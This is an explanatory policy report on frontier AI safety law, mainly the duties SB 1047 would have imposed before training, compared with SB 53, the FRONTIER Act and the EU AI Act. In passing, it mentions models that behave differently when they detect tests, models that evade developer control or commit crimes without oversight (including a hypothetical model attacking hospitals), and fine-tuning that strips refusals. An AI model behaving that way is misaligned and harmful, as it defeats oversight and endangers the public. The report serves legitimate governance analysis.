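# Safety duties before training: what frontier AI developers must put in place before a model exists

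## How a frontier model is trained and when a safety duty can begin

A pre-training safety duty legally requires the developer of a very large AI model to put safeguards and internal procedures in place before it starts training the model. The fullest version so far is section 22603(a) of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill also had a second set of duties, which would have applied before the developer used the trained model or let anyone else use it.

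Once a model exists, a safety duty can work in the familiar way, with the company testing its product and showing that the results are good enough before selling it. A duty that applies before training is more unusual because there is nothing to test yet. What a law can sensibly require at that point depends on how developers make these models and what they know at each step.

### From the plan to the product

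Work on a frontier model (the usual legal name for the largest general-purpose models) starts with planning and with buying computing power, or "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the resources for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer has to secure the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be well before the run starts.

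Laws measure that size in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and the size of a run is the total from start to finish. The usual threshold in American laws is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The chips sit in a training cluster, a large set of machines connected closely enough to work on one model at once. SB 1047 defines a computing cluster as machines linked by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At top speed, the smallest cluster that meets this definition would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run slower than that, and at a third of top speed the same run would take about five weeks.

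The thresholds are set in total operations, so a slower cluster also crosses them if it runs for long enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mistakenly expands "FLOPs" as operations per second when it describes the thresholds.

Staff must also assemble the training data by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet, deleting duplicates, and filtering out some of the harmful material, which can include dangerous technical knowledge. This is the developer's last chance to shape what the model will learn before training begins.

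The developer then begins pre-training, the first and usually the largest training stage. A model is a network of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection. At the start, the weights are more or less random and a language model produces gibberish. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. SB 1047 uses the term "initial training" for the training that first produces a model large enough to fall under the bill.

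A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The weights are therefore worth stealing long before the developer has a product to sell.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples (fine-tuning), and they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Post-training used to be a modest addition to pre-training, but since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone. This complicates a duty that falls due before pre-training, because a growing share of the model's abilities comes afterwards, from methods the developer may not have chosen when the run began.

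Next, engineers build the model into a system, with an interface, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and tools such as web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, including GPT-5. The developer can then deploy the system internally, for its own staff and research, or externally, for customers. External release can mean offering access through a website or a programming interface, which the developer can cut off. It can also mean publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which the developer cannot recall them. After release, the developer monitors the system and updates it, often by fine-tuning the model further, so the stages overlap and repeat.

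### Four moments at which a duty can attach

A law can impose a duty on the developer before training, during training, before internal use, or before release. The timing matters because the developer's knowledge is very different at each stage.

Before training, the developer knows the planned size of the run, the data, the cluster and its security, its own staff, and how its earlier models turned out. It does not know what the new model will be able to do. It can forecast, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A duty that applies before training therefore has to be mostly about the model's surroundings: who can access the cluster, whether anyone can stop the run, who is in charge, and what tests will follow once the model exists. SB 1047 divided its requirements roughly this way. According to a later summary by a California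 Assembly committee, it required written protocols and a shutdown capability before training, and risk assessments and safeguards for the model itself afterwards.

During training, developers save copies of the partly trained model's weights at intervals. They can test these copies and track how fast the prediction error is falling. This gives them some evidence about the finished model, but it tends to underestimate what that model will be able to do, because a half-trained copy without post-training is usually less capable.

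European law applies from the start of this period. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and its recitals call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, as the law firm Freshfields notes. European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 take that life "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by the trade site PPC Land. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The foreseeability condition can make the notice due much earlier, since a company that has reserved a cluster for a run of that size can presumably foresee reaching the threshold before training starts.

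Requiring cybersecurity "before training" rather than "from the start of training" makes little practical difference, because a company that must protect a model from day one has to install the protection beforehand. The difference is larger for paperwork and the authority to start training. Under SB 1047, a developer would have broken the law by starting a training run without a finished protocol.

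Before internal use, the developer has a complete model and can examine it at length, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report adds that models now distinguish test settings from real ones more often. Outsiders know very little about what companies do with unreleased models.

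SB 1047's second set of duties would have applied at this point, before any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. A company that used an unreleased model to write its everyday software would have triggered them. California's current law, SB 53, is less strict. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

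Safety duties have traditionally begun at release, when the developer knows most about the model. By then it has test results, often experience from internal use, and perhaps findings from outside evaluators. It can also test the filters as well as the model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models at this stage because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The MONITOR Act, now before the US Senate, would go further and require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

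By the time a model is released, its weights have existed for months, a thief may already have them, and the company may have been running the model on its own systems throughout. Later duties rest on better evidence but come too late to prevent some harms, which is the main reason to want a duty before training. The main reason to doubt such a duty is that it is hard to write without evidence about the model.

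### Technical and organisational measures

SB 1047 defines its central document, the safety and security protocol, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks throughout its life. A technical measure works through hardware or software. The bill's clearest example is the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which means halting the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controls. A later federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

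An organisational measure works through people and their responsibilities. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to name senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors follow the protocol. Technical and organisational measures depend on each other. A shutdown mechanism does little good if no one on duty has the authority to use it, or if nobody has decided what would justify using it, so the bill would also have required the protocol to describe the conditions for a shutdown. A company can do all of this before it has trained a model.

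### Who can enforce what

Safety duties for frontier developers appear in four kinds of document. These documents can look very similar, but they differ in who can act when a company ignores the duties.

SB 53 is a statute, so California's attorney general can sue large developers for up to one million dollars per violation. A bill can't be enforced until the legislature passes it and the executive signs it, or the legislature overrides a veto. SB 1047 never became law, so no developer has ever owed the duties in its section 22603(a).

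Bills also differ in how far along they are. The FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act was still an outline on 19 November, when Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said they were seeking expert input on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It has since become a discussion draft. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

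The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Kodama and Chen give the example of Meta, which declined to sign and must therefore show by other adequate means that it complies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had full powers to demand information, order changes or recalls, and impose fines. The guidelines that date a model's life from pre-training are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, are not binding in themselves. A developer would still be rash to ignore them, because the Commission enforces the Act.

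A voluntary framework is a company's own published policy on severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. On its own, such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. Government involvement does not necessarily change that. In early December 2026 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

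The distinction between the last category and the first is becoming less clear. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Because the company writes the commitments that the state can fine it for breaking, a company that promises little under such a law faces little risk of a fine.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No American statute contains a pre-training duty as full as the one in the bill Newsom vetoed. California, New York and Illinois have instead enacted laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills in Congress, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of them pending. They judge SAFE the strongest, partly because it would have government evaluators test models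 before both internal and external deployment, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the EU, duties apply from the start of pre-training.

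## Which models, developers and harms the duty covers

An untrained model has no capabilities to measure, so a law that applies before training has to identify it by the resources the developer plans to use. The American and European texts all use computing power, and the American ones add a financial test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024), one advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can estimate its compute before training and predict whether the law will cover the model. The main weakness the paper identifies is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

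### The thresholds

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, covered two kinds of models. A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer had to calculate these costs using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training or fine-tuning, even if it owned its chips and paid less.

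"Developer" meant anyone who performed the initial training by either route, regardless of the company's size or its plans for the model. A laboratory training a model purely for its own use would therefore have owed the duties. Government laboratories would not have, because the bill's definition of a "person" covered only individuals and nongovernmental bodies.

A state agency was to update the two operation counts every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have moved only with inflation unless the legislature passed a new law. Bullock and colleagues trace how the bill came to include a cost test. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 had none, and also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that alternative and added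 the $100 million floor. The change would have narrowed the bill's coverage over time, since computing power tends to get cheaper. It also made the bill easier to apply before training, because a developer can calculate a model's cost before building it but can only guess at its performance.

SB 53, California's current law, uses the same 10^26 threshold without a cost test. Its definitions, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, make someone a frontier developer if they have trained or "initiated the training of" a frontier model and have used, "or intends to use", that much computing power. Because intended use counts, a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run rather than weeks later, when the running total passes 10^26. But a company preparing its first frontier model is not yet a frontier developer just before training starts, when SB 1047's duties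 would have fallen due.

SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with no revenue could train the largest model in the world and not be subject to them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53 but leaves out the words about intention. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company one week into its first such run has started training, but a lawyer could argue that its model is not yet a frontier model. The bill's tiers for larger developers depend on spending as well as revenue, both over the previous 36 months, and a company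 must meet both thresholds to enter a tier. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover some high-spending startups that SB 53's upper tier misses, but a startup with no revenue would still not be covered.

The EU sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25. The law presumes that a model above the line has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the company can try to rebut this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let it use forecast benchmark results to do so, but not the argument that its planned safeguards will make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. Companies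 should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. Unlike SB 1047, the European rules apply to companies that put a model on the market or are training one that they intend to put on the market.

| Text | Computing power | Money | Link to a model still to be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26, or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost over $100 million, or fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Duties fall due before initial training |
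| SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26, including later training | Upper tier: revenue over $500 million in a year | Training has started and the developer intends to use that much |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Over 10^26, including later training | Large: revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Training has started |
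| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25, including later training | None | Developer can foresee passing the line |

### One training run at two prices

The Commission's guidelines include a standard approximation for the compute that a large language model needs:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models P should count only the active parameters.

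Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a little over the American threshold and twelve times the European one.

The cost of the run depends on the speed of the chips. The Commission's examples put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. No real run keeps every chip at its peak, so we assume 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak. At that rate, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 100,000 chips.

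SB 1047 would have covered the run only if the price per chip-hour was above about $1.20. The run costs $167 million at $2 per chip-hour, which the bill would have covered, and $83 million at $1, which it would not. The model and any dangers it posed would be the same at either price.

On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million when chips rent for $1.44 an hour. At higher prices the operation count determines who is covered, but at lower prices the cost test raises the effective threshold, to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 an hour and 2.9 × 10^26 at 50 cents. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would hardly ever have mattered. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million at $2 an hour, and would cost less than $10 million only if the price fell below 48 cents.

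The bill left developers to reasonably assess the cost, without specifying which chip or rental contract length to assume. A company near the threshold would have had some choice over these assumptions. It would also have been uncertain about the operation count. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 with a 30 percent margin of error ranges from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26.

Compute thresholds also go out of date, and the texts differ in how they allow for this. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to moving it. Judging from the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the AI Act amendments that took effect in July do not seem to have changed it either. The Commission can at least change the figure. SB 53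 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could raise the thresholds but never lower them. That looks like a mistake, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a regulator might one day need to lower the thresholds.

### Hard cases

SB 1047's pre-training duties would have applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", but the bill did not define initial training. This causes no problem for a single planned run that starts from scratch and ends well above the threshold for a covered model, but developers increasingly train models in other ways.

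Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, so the model passes 10^26 only in the second stage. SB 53 clearly counts both stages, because its total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If the company planned both from the outset, it becomes a frontier developer when pre-training begins. SB 1047 is less clear. Its definition of fine-tuning covers only further training of a model that is already covered, so the reinforcement learning here either counts as part of the initial training or does not count. It probably does count, since the threshold refers to all the computing power used to train the model. A developer that planned the second stage would then have needed its safeguards before the first. However, the bill does not specify whether to price the second stage's computing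 power at the rates in effect when pre-training began or when reinforcement learning began, perhaps a year later.

Continued training of an old model raises a similar problem. A company might take last year's model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and add 3 × 10^25 more. SB 53 counts both amounts, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. SB 1047's fine-tuning route does not apply, because last year's model was not covered, so coverage under that bill again depends on whether the old compute counts towards "initial" training. If it does, the developer should have had its protocol ready before the original run, which finished a year ago. A sensible court would presumably accept a protocol put in place before the new training began, but the text does not provide for that.

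The rules differ for those who modify a model that someone else made. SB 1047 would have treated anyone who put 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million into fine-tuning a covered model as the developer of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, an outside company normally takes on the original developer's role if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the example run is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider who used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model would have been a developer under SB 1047 but normally would not be one in Europe. SB 53 makes a person a frontier developer only if that person's own computing reaches the threshold, so modest changes to someone else's frontier model aren't enough.

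SB 1047 extended its duties to "covered model derivatives", but its list of these included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap looks accidental, and the original model's developer could still have been responsible for any resulting harm if that model had "materially enabled" it.

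Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that it can transfer powerful capabilities for a fraction of the operations. The Commission excludes the compute that trained the parent model but counts the compute that generated the training examples, including any the developer discarded, unless the examples are publicly accessible. For instance, training a student model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold. But if the trillion-parameter model from the example generated those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is then 2.6 × 10^25, so the EU presumes that the student poses systemic risk. The student is still far below 10^26, and SB 1047 would not have treated it as a derivative either,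 because it is not a copy of its parent.

Under New York's original frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The state has since moved closer to California's approach and now defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

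The most awkward case for a pre-training duty is a run that grows beyond its planned compute. Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, likes the results, and continues to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 1047 would have required it to act before training began, when it had no reason to think that the bill applied. Either the company would have broken the law by changing its plan, or any developer could have avoided the duty by starting with a modest one. The European approach works better because a company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, and must notify the Commission if it learns that the total will exceed the threshold. SB 1047 could have achieved something similar by forbidding a run to pass 10^26 FLOP until the safeguards were in place.

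SB 1047 contained one check on convenient estimates. It would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer using enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so, and to keep records for seven years. Someone other than the developer would then have held evidence of its plans, but only if the developer rented its chips instead of using its own cluster.

### Regulating companies instead of models

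Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover the large companies at the frontier rather than distinguish between models. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

One of their arguments is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved through reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, and it's hard to see why that should be safer than running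 one big one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can define training compute well enough for long. Should a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, is every use of it training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is a small model built to that design also covered? They accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but worry that different states will answer them differently, that the answers will go out of date, and that companies will arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

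For duties that start before training, the strongest argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that many of the dangers at that stage are not tied to any particular model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal check. Banking law offers a precedent. American regulators supervise many financial firms as a whole, rather than only their individual products, because the products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

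A direct measure of dangerous capabilities would not solve the problem either, because nobody can apply it before training and it would give companies a reason not to look too closely at what their models can do.

An obvious objection is that money is an even cruder proxy than compute. A company can spend $1 billion on research without training anything dangerous, while a small team with an efficient method might train something very dangerous for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that risky models behind the frontier could proliferate, and that they would have no very good answer if that happened. They worry less about companies splitting up to stay under the spending limit, because courts have long experience of looking past such arrangements and there are few frontier developers to watch. SB 1047 included an instruction for courts to disregard corporate formalities in such cases.

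Compute also has practical advantages that its critics underrate. Bullock and colleagues stress that officials can measure and verify it, and that it is harder to manipulate than the other technical measures. In a few pages, the Commission has already answered several of the supposedly intractable questions about what to count. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, but compute used for safety tests or for failed experiments with discarded results does not. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think FLOP thresholds will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but even they want a clear rule of some kind, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether they are covered.

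A company-based rule also has to specify the order in which steps must happen. Cybersecurity, staff vetting and internal reporting lines can apply to a company all year round, and Ball and Ramakrishnan seem to be right about these. A plan for testing a particular model, or a mechanism for stopping a particular run, has to be tied to that model or run. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already mix the two approaches, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and money to decide how extensive each developer's duties are.

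### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Covered developers don't have to guard against everything that might go wrong. SB 1047 was concerned with "critical harm", which came in four forms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
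- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", and the FRONTIER Act follows its definition closely. Both require a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In SB 53 the model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with one of the same four types of weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

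Under SB 1047, a model had to "cause or materially enable" the harm, while under the later texts the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to it. None of the texts defines these phrases. In ordinary English, enabling something means making it possible, while contributing to it can mean only making it easier, so the later wording is probably broader. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 include harm that results from the storage of a model, so a developer can't treat an attack with stolen weights as solely the thief's responsibility.

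SB 1047 never specified how many casualties count as "mass" casualties. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is arbitrary but clear. SB 53's threshold for damage is $1 billion, twice SB 1047's, and its restriction to a single incident can matter even more. Suppose a model, on its own initiative, attacks 200 hospitals over several months and does $10 million of damage to each. The $2 billion total would have qualified under SB 1047, which expressly included a "series of cyberattacks". Under SB 53, the company could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

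**Public information.** All three texts exclude harm from information that people can already get elsewhere, but they differ on which sources count. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a *covered* model. A smaller AI model that anyone could download would have counted as such a source. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a source other than a foundation model of any size, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival chatbot provides the same information. They also require the publicly available information to be in "a substantially similar form".

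A developer is responsible only if its model materially contributed to the harm, not merely because the model was one component of a harmful system. If criminals build a hacking tool, a frontier model that finds the weaknesses the tool exploits has materially contributed to the damage, but one used only to translate the tool's menus has not.

### A model that gives partial help

These elements are easiest to understand when a model does only part of an attacker's work. Suppose a small group with a laboratory and some training wants to release a pathogen. A frontier model explains several published papers to the group and later, when an experiment keeps failing, works out why from the group's notes.

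The explanations probably fall under the exclusion for public information, at least if they add little to the papers. The diagnosis does not, because nobody has published an account of what went wrong in that laboratory. The case is less clear when a model collects scattered public facts and puts them in a useful order. SB 1047's wording favours the developer, since an ordinary person could have found each fact. SB 53's wording is less favourable, because there may be no public source that contains the facts in a similar form.

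Causation is harder to establish. If the group would have given up without the diagnosis, the model materially enabled the attack on any reading. If the group would have solved the problem itself after three more months, a developer could plausibly deny that the model enabled the attack, but would find it harder to deny that it contributed. SB 53 also requires "expert-level assistance", while the FRONTIER Act requires only assistance that is not publicly available, which could include modest help.

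Suppose the group attacks a power grid instead, and the model writes step-by-step instructions that human hackers follow. SB 1047 explicitly covered this case. SB 53 appears not to, because its weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons and its cyberattack clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act closes most of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the list. It is strange that California's current law is weaker here than the bill Newsom vetoed, since much hacking is likely to involve a person and a model working together.

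A developer cannot answer any of these questions before the model is trained, but it can use the definitions to decide what to test for later, including whether the model adds anything to what a determined person could find without it.

### Harms outside the definitions

Most of the harms people complain about in AI today fall outside both definitions. Biased hiring decisions, sexual deepfakes, invasions of privacy and lost jobs do not involve weapons, cyberattacks or a model committing crimes on its own. A chatbot that encourages suicide may do terrible damage across many conversations, but each death is a separate incident. A fraudster who uses a model to cheat thousands of pensioners is supervising it, so SB 53's clause on theft does not cover the scheme. Most ordinary accidents are excluded too. If a hospital's staff follow a model's bad advice and 60 patients die, the deaths exceed SB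 53's casualty threshold, but the model has done none of the three things on the list.

SB 1047's fourth category might have covered a few such cases if they were serious enough. SB 53 has no equivalent category, and it excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes most military use. It does count damage to intangible property, which might include shares, whereas the FRONTIER Act specifically excludes any loss in the value of equity.

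The EU's concept of systemic risk is much wider. It sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage, and it includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A European developer may therefore have to consider mass discrimination or manipulation from the start of pre-training, whereas SB 1047 would have left those harms to other laws.

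## What SB 1047 required before training could begin

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), Section 22603 lists the eight pre-training duties in subdivision (a) and deals with the finished model in subdivisions (b) and (c). The bill mostly set goals and left the methods to the developer. For example, it prescribed no particular way to secure a model or shut it down, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text points out.

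### Security and shutdown

The first duty was to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, which might include rules on who can copy the weights, encryption, and locks on the server room. These had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe "post-training modifications", a term that covered fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. The developer therefore had to guard against an employee secretly removing a model's refusals as well as against theft.

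The security protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who try to gain long-term access to a network. The developer can only estimate those risks before training, so the level of security the bill required depended partly on that estimate.

The second duty was to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could still publish its weights. The bill did not order anyone to carry out a shutdown, but a developer that did so had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example because a power company had come to rely on the model.

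### The safety and security protocol

The third duty was to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The bill's definition required the protocol to make compliance with its own rules a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, so a developer that broke the rules during a training run would have had to stop or correct the breach. The bill also listed nine elements the protocol had to include, (A) to (I).

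Element (A), the core of the plan, required the protocol to specify protections and procedures that, if staff carried them out successfully, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. "Producing" includes making a dangerous model that the developer never releases.

Element (B) required the developer to write the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. "We limit access to the weights appropriately" would presumably fail, while "Only the twelve people on this list may copy the weights, and the system logs every copy" would pass.

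Element (C) was a testing procedure for evaluating, with reasonable care, whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Testing a model with its filters on makes sense if customers can reach it only through the company's website, but much less sense if someone might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them, since anyone who has the files can run the model without the filters.

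Element (D) required a detailed description of how the tests would assess the risks from later modifications. Such modifications can require very little data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Testing a model that refuses to discuss pathogens therefore reveals little about what it could do after a little extra training. To satisfy element (D), a developer might have planned to train the refusals away and connect the model to outside tools before measuring its abilities.

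Element (E) required the tests to address the less direct danger that someone could use the model to modify itself or other models, or to create a new covered model, in a way that leads to critical harm. For example, a model might be unable to design a weapon but able to write the training code for a model that could.

Elements (F) and (G) overlap. They required the developer to describe in detail how it would fulfil all its obligations under the act and how it intended to implement the safeguards in section 22603. In practice, this brought some later work forward, because the developer had to explain before training how it would assess the finished model.

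Element (H) was a detailed description of the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which the bill left the developer to choose. Reasonable conditions might have included the theft of the weights, or a test on a partly trained copy that revealed a dangerous ability for which no safeguard was ready. A developer that wanted to avoid ever shutting down might have named conditions so extreme that they would never occur, although a court could have held a poor protocol against the developer when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

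Element (I) was the procedure for changing the protocol. It was one of the weaker points in the bill, which set no limits on what the developer could change. The developer only had to publish a materially modified version within 30 days. In the earlier example of a five-week run on 100,000 chips, a company could have loosened a rule in the first week and told the public when the run was nearly over.

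### Staff, records and publication

The remaining duties in subdivision (a) were meant to ensure that the protocol was used in practice. The fourth required the developer to implement it as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and monitor and report on its implementation. The fifth required the developer to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use plus five years. It is unclear how long a developer would have had to keep the copy for a model it never offered to anyone else. The sixth required the developer to review the protocol every year in light of the model's changing capabilities and industry best practices.

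The seventh duty was to post the protocol conspicuously and send it to the attorney general. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full version, which was exempt from California's public records law. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considers this kind of transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law.

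The eighth duty was a catch-all that required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. A company could not defend an obvious gap in its precautions by saying that the first seven duties did not cover it.

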